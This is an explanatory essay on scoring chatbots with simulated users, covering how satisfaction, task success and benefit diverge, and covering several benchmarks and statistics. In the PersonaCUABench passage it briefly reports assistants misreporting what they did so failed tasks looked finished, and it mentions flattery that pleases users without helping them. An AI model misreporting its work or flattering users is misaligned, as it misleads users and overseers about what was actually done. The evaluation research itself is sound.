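# Scoring chatbots with simulated users: how satisfaction is measured and where the scores mislead

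## What simulated users are and what their satisfaction stands for

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to a chatbot. Developers use simulated users to test a chatbot, here called the assistant, without recruiting people for every test. The model writes the user's messages, the assistant answers them, and afterwards a language model, sometimes the same one, scores how satisfied the user was. The approach grew out of work on telephone timetable and booking systems in the 1990s, and developers now use it in customer service, software work, tutoring and medical advice.

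The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a trip-planning test in which the simulated user receives a profile, which is a description of the person it has to play. The profile specifies two travellers, two cities in New York, a liking for Mexican and Indian food, and a budget of $6,300. In a conversation invented here for illustration, the simulated user asks for help with a trip to New York, and the assistant plans a week in Manhattan for one person. The user replies that there are two of them and that they want a second city, so the assistant adds Buffalo. The user then mentions the budget, the assistant drops two hotel nights to fit it, and the user says thank you and ends the conversation.

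A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so this conversation took three turns to satisfy the user. A second assistant might talk to a simulated user with the same profile, ask about numbers and budget straight away, and finish in two turns. If a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares replies, reads both conversations and prefers the second, the first assistant loses. An assistant's win rate is the share of such comparisons it wins. The judge might still rate the first conversation 4 out of 5 when scoring it alone. A developer who reports only that rating will make the first assistant look better than a developer who reports only the loss would.

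### Writing the messages and evaluating the assistant

The model in such a test both writes the user's messages and evaluates the assistant. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in τ-bench, a set of airline and shop service tasks. They measured separately how closely each model's messages and ratings matched people's. Of the 16 models in their main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, but its messages were the furthest from people's in style. A developer who has checked a simulated user's ratings therefore still knows little about how realistic its messages are.

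The simulated user must also know things that the assistant does not. If the assistant in the trip example could read the profile, it would produce a two-city plan for $6,300 immediately, and the test would not show whether it asks the right questions. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much such a leak inflates results. Their scenes gave each of two characters a private goal, such as paying $80 for a chair on sale at $100. In one condition, two models each saw only their own character's goal; in another, both models saw both goals; in a third, a single model wrote the whole conversation. They ran 450 simulations per model and condition, and GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10 how far the characters reached their goals. Scores were significantly higher whenever the models could see both goals. A single model writing both sides of a bargain always closed the deal,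 while separate models tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. Human raters also found the single-model conversations more natural, so a natural transcript does not show that the test was sound. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and the size of the gap may well be different today, but the reason for it does not depend on the model.

### Why not a fixed list of questions, or real people

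A fixed list of questions costs less to run than a simulated user and works for testing single answers, but in a conversation the user's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. If the assistant asks how many people are travelling, a pre-written message about restaurants makes no sense. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that recorded conversations have the same problem, because they don't include how the user would have answered if the assistant had asked a question instead of guessing. A simulated user supplies that missing answer. For this reason, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a kind of world model, one that predicts what comes next from the state of a conversation and a candidate reply.

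*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recorded conversations distort a model's scores. It took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in a live conversation with a simulated user. When one model was placed at the final point of the other's recorded conversation and only its last reply was scored, the verdict changed to match the other model's in about 60% of cases. When only the user messages were reused and the model wrote all its own replies, the verdict changed in 46% to 54% of cases. (The paper uses "replay" only for this second arrangement; elsewhere the word usually means scoring a reply at a fixed point.) When a model received its own earlier conversation, the corresponding figures were 0% and 3.6%. The two models disagreed on all these cases, which leaves the most room for verdicts to change. Even so, the overall pass rates were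 similar, at 32.5% for final replies alone, 35.0% with recorded user messages and 36.5% live, so an average can look about right even when many of the individual verdicts match another model's.

Exam questions are also a poor substitute for testing chatbots with people. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) put 396 multiple-choice questions to two models directly, then had people work through the same questions by chatting with those models. Accuracy per question in the two settings correlated at only about 0.45, when it would have been 0.88 or more if both settings measured the same thing. GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by 5 to 9 points when people answered with their help.

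Having people hold all the conversations is expensive and slow. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 workers for their main study at $5 each plus bonuses, which comes to $3,250 in base pay to compare two models once. A team that changes its assistant every week would have to pay and wait every week, and each new group of participants would differ from the last, so a change in the score might come from the participants rather than the assistant. Hand-labelled test sets are also expensive because, as *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes, every new kind of task needs new conversations and labels. With simulated users, a developer can rerun the same profiles overnight. Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), in *Sim4IA-Bench*, accept that simulation is scalable and controllable, but they observe that researchers share little understanding of what a good simulator is, which makes simulators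 easier to build than to check.

### Satisfaction, success and benefit

Satisfaction is how content the user is with the conversation. It is easy to confuse with several related concepts. Task success means that the outcome meets a fixed criterion, such as a correct answer or a changed booking. Helpfulness is how good a judge thinks a reply is. Preference is a choice between two replies or conversations. Benefit is what the person has gained once the conversation is over.

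A student who wants to try a step alone asks a maths tutor for a hint and gets a full, correct solution. The task has succeeded, but the student is annoyed. A judge who does not know what the student asked for may call the reply very helpful, and may prefer it to another tutor's terse hint. Whether the student benefited will not be clear until the next test. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) simulates this case. On matched maths tasks, satisfaction with the manner of help averaged 75.3 for profiles that wanted a hint first and 86.6 for profiles that wanted a demonstration. All 20 assistants scored higher with the profiles that wanted a demonstration. Because the students were simulated, the figures show how assistants treat a stated wish, not how much real students would mind.

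In the τ-bench experiment, where an automatic rule marks each run as a success or a failure, Zhou and colleagues found that the human customers judged 70.6% of the "failures" successful and 33% of the "successes" failed or only partly successful. This is partly because the rule checks for one exact final state of the database and does not separate a completed task from a correct refusal. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a computer, reports that simulated users also disagreed with the task results in both directions. Some were unhappy with tasks that the assistant had fully completed. Others took failed tasks for finished ones, either because the assistant had rightly stopped when asked or because it had misreported what it did, in which case their satisfaction should not count in its favour.

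### The chain of proxies

Simulated satisfaction stands for the satisfaction that real people would report, which in turn stands for whether the assistant served them well. A score is valid to the degree that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and a simulated score can lose validity at either step.

Simulated users often give scores at the very top of the scale. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected two sets of ratings for conversations in which language models played the users. The models gave their own conversations the top mark for detail 99.68% of the time, while outside annotators gave it 88.90% of the time. When nearly every conversation gets the same rating, developers cannot use it to tell which of two assistants is better. They also cannot always correct simulated results by subtracting a constant. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared task success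 with simulated users and with people in the United States, and found that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Reported satisfaction can also part company with good service. In *Substance over Style* (2025), a study of coaching chatbots, an agent that questioned users in the manner of an expert coach won only 3.22% of comparisons, and exploring the motivation behind a goal went with lower satisfaction. Perhaps the experts are wrong about what helps people change, or perhaps the users disliked something that would have done them good. The satisfaction scores cannot settle it. (Flattery raises the same doubt more sharply, since it can please a user and do nothing else.)

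A medical trial provides the best test of whether results from simulated users predict benefit to real people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten scenarios of illness, asking what might be wrong and what to do. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group using whatever they normally would, mostly internet search, did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. The trial did not measure satisfaction, and its models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so it does not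 show how today's assistants would do. But developers use exam questions and simulated patients to detect failures like this one, and neither predicted it.

### From PARADISE to language models

The idea of replacing a satisfaction survey with a calculation is from 1997, when Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, set out a way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems. People talk to the system and fill in a survey. The evaluator records task success, using a statistic called kappa (κ) that corrects for lucky guesses, and counts costs such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. Linear regression then finds the weights with which success and costs best predict the survey answers:

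Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here each cᵢ is a cost, α and wᵢ are the weights, and N puts every quantity on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The paper works through an example with made-up data for 16 users of two train timetable systems. The weights are 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repairs. System A gets the details right more often, but system B scores higher, 0.44 against −0.44, because its users spend far fewer utterances on repairs. Once the weights are known, the evaluator can predict satisfaction from the logs instead of running surveys. Walker and colleagues warned against carrying the weights over to other systems or tasks. A review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), says PARADISE is a widely used baseline but that evaluators now apply it much less to sophisticated chatbots.

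PARADISE still needed people to hold the conversations. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to build satisfaction into the simulated user. Their dataset, USS, holds 6,800 dialogues in which annotators rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5 before each user message. A 1 meant the system failed to understand the request, a 4 meant it met the request but with extra turns or unwanted information, and a 5 meant it met the request completely and efficiently. The three-turn trip plan would get a 4. Satisfaction mattered to the simulation because it changes what users do next. After a misunderstanding, about 64% explained further, 17% asked for a human agent and 10% gave up. Sun and colleagues trained models to predict the rating and the type of the user's next action, but left writing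 the message to later work. A basic weakness is that the annotators were not the users, so the ratings are outsiders' guesses at satisfaction.

*DEUS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) modelled satisfaction as patience. A user starts with a budget that depends on the difficulty of the task, and every turn reduces it. The user leaves when the task is done or the budget is gone, and satisfaction is whatever remains, or zero after a failure. In one version, the budget was the number of details in the request plus the number of subject areas, and each turn took off one point plus one for each detail the system raised. A restaurant request with six details therefore starts at 7. Two turns that raise two details each take off 6 points in total and leave 1. If the table is booked by then, satisfaction is 1; if not, one more question exhausts the budget. The simulated users followed fixed rules. In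 1,500 real conversations between paid workers and competing systems, the remaining budget correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of how appropriate the replies were. Some successful conversations ended with no budget left. The researchers suspected, among other things, that people who are paid to chat do not run out of patience as the model assumes.

With language models, simulated users no longer need rules. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes how testing changed. Early tests supplied a human-written conversation history and scored a single reply. Later tests used pre-written user messages, and then language models began to play the user in flight booking and patient interviews. A prompt with a profile, some hidden facts and an instruction to reveal them gradually is enough to start. Some of these tests still use a patience budget. In the trip-planning test, GPT-4o wrote the user's messages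 and graded the assistant's actions on a five-point scale, and these grades determined when the user gave up.

### Three statistics

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when the order is reversed. If people rank five assistants and simulated users swap only the bottom two, ρ is 0.9. Because ρ depends only on order, a simulated user that scores every assistant one point higher than people do still gets a ρ of 1.

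Simulated satisfaction can correlate with reported satisfaction, and reported satisfaction with benefit, without simulated satisfaction correlating with benefit. Suppose the first correlation is 0.7 and the second is 0.5. The correlation between simulated satisfaction and benefit can then lie anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, since the limits are 0.7 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)). Researchers would have to measure benefit to narrow that range.

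Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the PARADISE example, system A conveyed 79.5% of the details correctly, with 7.9% expected by chance, so κ = 0.716 / 0.921, or 0.777. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. In the shopping dialogues of USS, 83% of ratings were a 3, so a program that always answers 3 would be right 83% of the time but have a kappa of zero. One of the trained models reached a ρ of 0.55 on those dialogues with a kappa of only 0.13. The annotators' agreement across USS was 0.574, which is moderate.

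A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built so that in repeated samples 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true value. An assistant that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has a 60% win rate, with an interval of roughly 50% to 70%. With 240 wins in 400, the interval shrinks to about 55% to 65%. The interval covers only sampling error, so adding more conversations with a biased simulated user narrows the range but doesn't correct the bias.

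## Building a simulated user

The quickest way to make a simulated user is to give a chat model a one-sentence prompt: "You are a user planning a trip to New York for two people, with two cities, Mexican and Indian food and a budget of $6,300." The model will probably open with something like this invented message: "Hello! I'm planning a trip to New York for two and would love your help. We'd like to visit two cities, we enjoy Mexican and Indian food, and our total budget is $6,300. Could you please suggest a detailed itinerary? Thank you so much!"

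With this prompt, the simulated user gives the assistant every fact in the first message. In the earlier trip example, one assistant guessed what the user wanted and another asked. Given this message, both would write a good plan in one turn, the user would thank both, and they would tie.

### Why a chat model makes a poor user

Developers train chat models to give complete, well-organised and courteous answers, and these habits persist when the models are told to play a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, prompted several chat models to act as users and told them to spread information over several messages, keep it short and make the occasional typo. A detector of AI-written text rated GPT-4o's opening messages as 3% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real people's. In another test, the simulated user had asked a quiz question, and the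 assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in about 61% of cases, compared with only about 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better user. The chat models also rarely ended the conversation where the real person had.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* shows how much these habits differ from what people do. In the study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations with assistants about four kinds of task: choosing gifts, planning travel, planning meals and learning a skill. Language models with 85 profiles held another 1,856 conversations on the same kinds of task. GPT-4o then classified the users' behaviour, and manual checks on a sample agreed with its classifications at least 89% of the time.

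| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite in tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Length of a user message, in tokens (word pieces) | 178 | 37 |
| Turns per conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Own rating of practical usefulness, 0 to 2 | 1.997 | 1.573 |

Most people gave no feedback on an answer and just asked their next question. They also ran into more invented facts than the simulated users did, which *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* attributes to their narrower questions, such as requests for a weather forecast or a link to a course. Broken links won't show up in a test if the simulated user never asks for a link.

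People talked to assistants from several companies and worked from 79 task descriptions, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models and worked from 22. These differences may account for part of the gap in ratings. Neither seems likely to explain the promises, though, and Zhou and colleagues, who compared 31 simulators with people, also found the simulators too cooperative.

### Goal, hidden facts, profile and style

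A fuller specification counters these habits one at a time, starting with the goal. Naous and colleagues found that a simulator without a goal could not be directed toward a task, while one whose goal contained every detail recited it. They settled on a summary of what the user wants that leaves out the particulars. "Plan a summer holiday in New York State" is such a summary, unlike the sentence in the bare prompt. Even then, the simulator repeats some of the goal's wording. On average, 7.7% of the content words in GPT-4o's messages overlapped with its goal, compared with 1.7% for real people.

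The particulars go into a separate list of facts that the user knows and the assistant doesn't. The list has to cover whatever a sensible assistant might ask, because the model playing the user will make up any answer it lacks, and two assistants may then be tested on different customers. How much goes on the list also affects the score. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) separates what a simulated user asks for outright from what the assistant has to infer from the user's circumstances. GPT-5 scored 76.9 out of 100 for meeting the stated wishes and 48.9 for the unstated ones. The unstated wishes may have been harder in other ways too, but a developer who moves requirements from the goal to the hidden list should expect the same assistant to score lower.

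A profile gives the simulated user an age, a job, tastes and habits, but it can make the simulation less realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains and had simulators attempt the same tasks. Some simulators were told only that they were "a human user", and others had a profile made for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Real people wrote 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 with the generic description and 2,102 with the detailed profile. The detailed profile also widened the gap between GPT-5.2 and real people in how much they disclosed about health, relationships and plans, probably because the model tries to work in everything in the profile. The extra context makes the assistant's task easier, which probably raises its score. Profiles are still useful because,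 as *SimulatorArena* found, detailed ones bring simulated ratings closer to people's, but the prompt should say that the profile is there to guide choices and not to be recited.

Simulated users need separate instructions for writing style, and vague ones such as "be terse" have little effect. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that produces style instructions, and kept the versions whose simulated customers most resembled real ones. The resulting instructions were concrete: use lower case and shorthand, leave the order number out of the opening message, and answer only one requested field at a time. Sixteen annotators then read 87 conversations without knowing who had written the user's side. They took these simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the default simulator and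 80.0% for real people.

The simulated user's style can change the score in two ways. First, the assistant may misread a roundabout request that it would have handled well if it were worded clearly. Naous and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o solves a coding problem for a direct simulated user but fails it for one who paraphrases. Second, the user's style can influence the judge. A person who reads a transcript that ends "perfect, thank you so much!" has little reason to give it a 2, and a language model would probably score it similarly.

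### Deciding when the user reveals something

The simplest rule for revealing information is that the simulated user answers whatever the assistant asks. This is reasonable for planning a holiday but not for a conversation about grief or a failing marriage, because people don't tell their worst fears to anyone who asks. Under this rule, an assistant can learn everything by asking one question after another, and it will be scored as if it had understood the user.

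With disclosure gating, a simulated user reveals more only as the assistant gains its trust. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, included a gate of this kind in August 2026. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gave the full rules a month later. Its simulated user has a hidden trust level from 0 to 4, which limits how much it may say. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that every part of the method has precedents. One of the closest is a virtual therapy patient from June 2026 whose openness depends on what the therapist does.

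| Level | What the companion must have done | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Surface facts |
| 1 | Asked a relevant open question, or let the topic come up naturally | Surface facts |
| 2 | Put the user's feeling into words accurately, without judging it or burying it in advice | Feelings |
| 3 | Kept that up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
| 4 | Received a disclosure of feelings without avoiding it or lecturing | Deepest fears |

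The companion cannot get past level 1 by only asking questions, however many it asks. It must reach level 2 before level 3, and level 3 before level 4.

One of the paper's profiles is a woman whose parents keep pushing her to meet marriage prospects. She complains about the pressure straight away. If the companion accurately describes her resentment, the level rises to 2 and she may admit that she does want someone, which she laughs off until then. If it stays attentive for two exchanges and then listens to her talk about her last relationship without lecturing, it reaches level 4. She may now say that she is afraid nobody will ever want her, though her profile still allows her to keep that to herself. Telling her that she is no longer young lowers the level by one and makes her guarded. A bland reply at level 4 drops it to level 1. That seems harsh compared with the penalty for an insult,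 but otherwise a companion could reach the top level and stay there by using empty phrases.

Warmth alone does not get the simulated user to open up either. *CompanionBench* gives the example of a woman who is terrified of her coming wedding. The warmest of three sample replies assures her that she and her fiancé will be very happy. Her profile says she withdraws when someone tries to talk her out of her fear, so she answers "mm" and closes up.

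To build the simulator, Liu, He and colleagues generated conversations in which one model classified each of the companion's replies and a fixed program updated the level. They then trained another model on both these and real conversations. The generated conversations were essential. The researchers scored each simulator by how much more often a user got as far as sharing feelings with a good companion than with an offensive one, with 0 meaning that the companion's behaviour made no difference. A simulator trained only on generated conversations scored 0.61, and one trained only on real conversations scored 0.08. Raters had judged the companion good in only 2.28% of the real conversations, so those conversations contained few examples of a companion earning a user's trust.

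The same paper has some of the clearest evidence that changing the simulator alone can change the scores. The researchers ran 12 companion chatbots against several simulators with the same judge. When they replaced the benchmark's simulator with GPT-5.1, prompted to play the same users, every chatbot's score rose, on average by about half a point on the benchmark's rubric, but no chatbot moved more than two places in the ranking. When they trained simulators without the statements that tie each secret to a gate, the scores did not detectably change, but chatbots moved by up to three places. Rerunning the original simulator with a different random seed moved them by one place. A developer who checks only the scores or only the ranking would therefore miss one of these effects.

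It is less certain that people behave like this. In real conversations, deep material came up more often after a gate had opened, but the gate did not predict how deep a person eventually went. People also tend to confide in machines more freely than in each other, and the ladder does not account for this. All the evidence is about companionship, and the researchers offer only untested sketches for other fields. They also say they have no evidence that the judge's scores match how people feel.

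### Patience, and permission to leave

Patience is either the number of turns a simulated user will tolerate or, as in *DEUS*, a budget that bad replies use up. In *LifeSim*, the user also reacts badly when a reply is too similar to an earlier one. Even a simple turn limit has a large effect on how many users end up satisfied. If an assistant satisfies 40% of the remaining users at each turn, 78% are satisfied within three turns and 95% within six. *LifeSim* allows 20 turns in one of its tests and three in another, while *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* required at least four turns and allowed at most ten.

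A patient simulated user may still have no way to give up. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the simulated customer in τ-bench, the airline and shop test, ends the conversation only once its goal is met, so it can't decide that it no longer wants the flight.

Chen compared simulated users with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and real parents, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of 374 conversations, Claude read the conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The simulated messages were about right for parents who eventually paid (0.09 of a step too keen), but 0.40 of a step too keen for those who didn't. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy",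 the simulated one asked the price. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 75% of simulated ones, so a pushy agent would look much better in simulation than it is.

The obvious fix is to tell the simulated user that it may be bored, curt or impatient. When Chen tried this on 200 conversations, the average error went from 0.24 of a step too keen to 0.04 too reluctant. But the instruction made simulated users more reluctant whether or not the real customer bought. Those standing in for buyers were now 0.19 of a step too reluctant, while those standing in for non-buyers were still 0.10 too keen. The gap between the two groups' errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. The instruction is worth including because it takes one sentence and corrects the average, but it does little to help distinguish two assistants that lose different customers.

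The study covers one unusual market, in which parents negotiate for their adult children, and a parent who doesn't buy may still be satisfied with the conversation. Its advantage is that the parents were spending their own money. In most comparisons, researchers pay the human participants and tell them what to want, so the participants have no reason to lose interest.

### The same traveller, specified in full

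A full specification for the traveller in the bare prompt might read as follows. The number of travellers, the cities, the food and the budget come from that prompt, and the rest is invented.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a plan for a summer holiday in New York State. |
| Facts held back | Two of you are going. You want to see a second city as well. You can spend $6,300 in all. Your sister has been ill and tires easily. |
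| Profile | You are a nurse, 41, travelling with your sister. You both like Mexican and Indian food. Let this guide what you accept; don't recite it. |
| Writing style | Write as you would on a phone: short, mostly lower case, one point per message. |
| Revealing information | Give a fact when the assistant asks for it or gets it wrong. Mention the illness only if the assistant has taken an interest in what the two of you can manage. |
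| Patience | Six turns. Take one off whenever the assistant asks for something you have already said. |
| Leaving | You may stop at any point, pleased or not, without explaining why. |

The first message might now be "thinking about new york this summer, where do i even start", which makes it possible to distinguish an assistant that asks questions from one that guesses. An assistant that answers with a week in Manhattan for one person will need several corrections. One that asks who is going and what they can spend will reach a suitable plan sooner, and if it also asks what pace would suit them, it may learn about the sister and plan shorter days.

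Both assistants will probably score lower than they did with the bare prompt, although neither has changed. Satisfaction scores from different specifications therefore can't be compared directly, and a score published without its specification is hard to interpret. A more difficult user also isn't always more realistic. Liu, He and colleagues note that a simulated user that never reveals anything would pass one of their own measures, which checks whether users give away secrets too easily. The limits on length, patience and disclosure should come from records of real users where a developer has them.

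### Prompting, training and simulated lives

The main attraction of prompting is that a specification can run on any chat model. Prompting needs no training, it works with a new model on the day of release, and anyone can read and change the prompt. It may be enough for a developer who only wants to rank several assistants, since the prompted GPT-5.1 barely changed the order of the 12 companions, but that is one result from one field.

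Adding profiles makes simulated users more varied, but profiles that a model invents make them only somewhat more realistic. Chopra and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real shop customers from simulated ones. On average, it gave the default simulator an 11% chance of being human. Ten profiles written by a model in a single request raised this to 29%, and instructions refined against real conversations raised it to 78%. Real customers got 95%. Most of the improvement came from the real conversations, which a developer with a new product will not have.

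The alternative is to train a model to act as a user. Naous and colleagues trained one, UserLM, on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Removing near-duplicates left about 384,000 conversations, of which they used 344,000 for training. GPT-4o wrote a one-line summary of what each person wanted. Given that summary and the conversation so far, the model learned to write the person's next message or, after the assistant's final reply, a marker that ends the conversation. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B with no assistant training, because models already trained as assistants were worse at predicting what people write.

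UserLM was better than the prompted models at stopping at the right point, and it kept to its original question 95% of the time when the assistant suggested another topic, against 71% for GPT-4o. The researchers then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when a prompted GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. UserLM passed on only about three quarters of the information in the task, against 85% for GPT-4o. It also made extra demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Real users leave out information and add demands, but so would a small model that loses track of its task, and the assistant's score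 would fall in either case.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* independently tested UserLM and six other simulators. UserLM came closest to real people in what it asked for and, by a wide margin, in how it reacted to replies. It had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. It also said too little, with 90 words per conversation compared with 150 for people, and when it asked for help with a job application, it left out the past clients and colleagues whom real applicants mention. UserLM writes messages but does not give ratings, so a satisfaction test still needs a separate judge.

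Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that training a model on people's exact words teaches it their tone and emojis, but that the model often expresses the opposite opinions. Their method describes a person's state in terms of belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. During training, the model reads a post or conversation and writes down, for example, what stance the person would take. A judge scores several such attempts by comparing them with what the person actually wrote, and the model learns from the scores. When the trained model simulates a user, it reasons about these states before writing a message.

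Simulating a user's state looks like the right target for measuring satisfaction, since satisfaction is a state and not a way of writing. HumanLM beat the best alternative on each of six datasets by 16.3% on average. In a separate test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and then rated three simulated answers for similarity to their own; 41.4% rated HumanLM's the most similar, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. But HumanLM averaged only 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of real responses. On conversations with chatbots, the only one of the six datasets that resembles a satisfaction test, it scored 6.1, against 5.8 for the best alternative and 2.5 for UserLM. The scoring also favours HumanLM, because it measures agreement in content, which HumanLM was trained for and UserLM was not. Neither model can yet predict what a particular person will say next in a conversation with an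 assistant.

LifeSim simulates what happened to the user before the conversation began, using a pool of a million profiles and records of how people move about a city. At each stop on a user's route, it decides at random whether something happens that calls for help, with a probability that depends only on the time since the last such event. If so, it considers the time, place and weather, retrieves nine things the user might want, and ranks them by how well they suit the person and the moment. It then picks one at random, favoring the higher-ranked ones, with about a 63% chance for the top candidate and about 23% for the second. Before responding to the assistant, the simulated user checks the assistant's reply against its memory, works out an emotion, and decides whether to continue.

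This takes far more effort than writing a prompt, and it is worthwhile only when the test involves the passage of time. To check whether an assistant remembers in June what the user said in March, a developer needs a simulated user with a history covering those months. The benchmark gives each of its 120 users ten events, and the assistants got worse at meeting unstated wishes as the history grew. A real log of that length would be hard to obtain and harder to publish. The developer instead gets events and wishes that a model generated as plausible for such a person, so an assistant that makes similar guesses about a typical nurse or student may look more perceptive than it is.

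## Counting turns until the simulated user is satisfied

With the traveller's specification written, the simplest way to compare two assistants is to count how many turns each needs to satisfy that traveller. The procedure is a loop:

1. The simulated user writes a message, based on its profile, its goal and the conversation so far.
2. The assistant replies.
3. A language model, which may be the one playing the user, reads the conversation and decides whether the user is satisfied. The test it applies is the stop rule.
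4. If the user is satisfied, the conversation ends and the program records the number of turns. Otherwise the loop returns to step 1.
5. If the conversation reaches a maximum length, called the turn cap, the program ends it and records the user as unsatisfied.

The result is the number of turns until the simulated user is satisfied. This number depends heavily on steps 3 and 5, even though it looks easier to interpret than a rating such as 8 out of 10, which readers may understand differently.

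### An early example

In *AI PERSONA*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test, mostly on GPT-4o, to see whether an assistant that learns about its user over many conversations satisfies that user sooner. Volunteers filled in profiles of themselves, and a language model used these as examples to write 200 more, covering demographics, personality, habits and preferences. Each profile came with 20 situations, such as looking for a job. A model removed anything that gave the profile away from the simulated users' opening messages, and the researchers then checked the messages by hand. The prompt tells simulated users that the assistant already knows them well, so they should explain their circumstances only after a reply that doesn't suit them.

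After each reply, the model playing the user reads the profile, the conversation and an ideal response written in advance, then answers either "satisfied" or "continue". The ideal response is only a reference, and the prompt leaves the decision to the simulated user. The published loop has no turn cap and no way for the user to give up, so it runs until the answer is "satisfied".

The assistants differed in the information they had about the user. One had none, one had the true profile, and one could retrieve past conversations that contained similar questions. Three others built a profile and updated it, one after every conversation, one after every three and one after every five. A judge also rated helpfulness and personalisation from 0 to 10.

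| What the assistant had | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Utterances to satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 7.96 | 7.35 | 2.24 |
| Similar past conversations | 8.07 | 7.48 | 2.89 |
| Learned profile, updated every conversation | 8.09 | 7.59 | 1.98 |
| Learned profile, updated every three | 8.29 | 7.63 | 1.81 |
| Learned profile, updated every five | 8.03 | 7.59 | 2.15 |
| The true profile | 8.34 | 7.78 | 1.78 |

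Wang and colleagues never define an utterance, but it most likely means a turn. It can't mean every message from either side, because the shortest possible conversation would then have two utterances, and the average with the true profile is 1.78. If an utterance is a turn, at least 22% of the conversations with the true profile ended after the first reply, or the average would be higher.

Retrieving past conversations raised both ratings slightly but made conversations 29% longer than they were with no information, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether to use retrieval. One reason is that the judge rated only the first reply in each conversation, while the turn count depends on all of them. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the retrieved conversations sometimes led the assistant to misread what the user currently wanted, and they suggest that the resulting replies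 may have confused the simulated user too.

The gains in the ratings may also be too small to mean much. When the researchers repeated the test on four other models with ten profiles each, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8.17 for helpfulness with no profile and 8.16 with the true one. Of the five models, counting GPT-4o, three were rated more helpful with a learned profile than with the true one, which the paper treats as the upper limit. Differences of about a tenth of a point, like those from retrieval, are therefore weak evidence. The extra 0.65 of a turn is more convincing, but the table gives no margin of error for it.

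The learned profiles improved with use. After just over ten updates, the assistant with the learned profile needed almost as few turns as the assistant with the true profile. Wang and colleagues also compared the two assistants' replies in pairs. The learned profile's win rate was higher in conversations 11–20 than in 1–10, and higher again in 21–32.

### The profile on both sides of the test

The top score of the assistant given the true profile is partly circular, because another personalised assistant used the same profile and situation to write the ideal response it had to match. The stop rule also uses the profile.

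Suppose the nurse from the last section asks where to eat on her first evening. Her profile mentions Mexican food, so the ideal response names a Mexican restaurant. An assistant that has seen the profile names one too, and the conversation ends. If the assistant hasn't seen it and suggests a good Italian restaurant nearby, the simulated nurse continues the conversation. A real nurse who likes Mexican food might have been happy with the Italian one.

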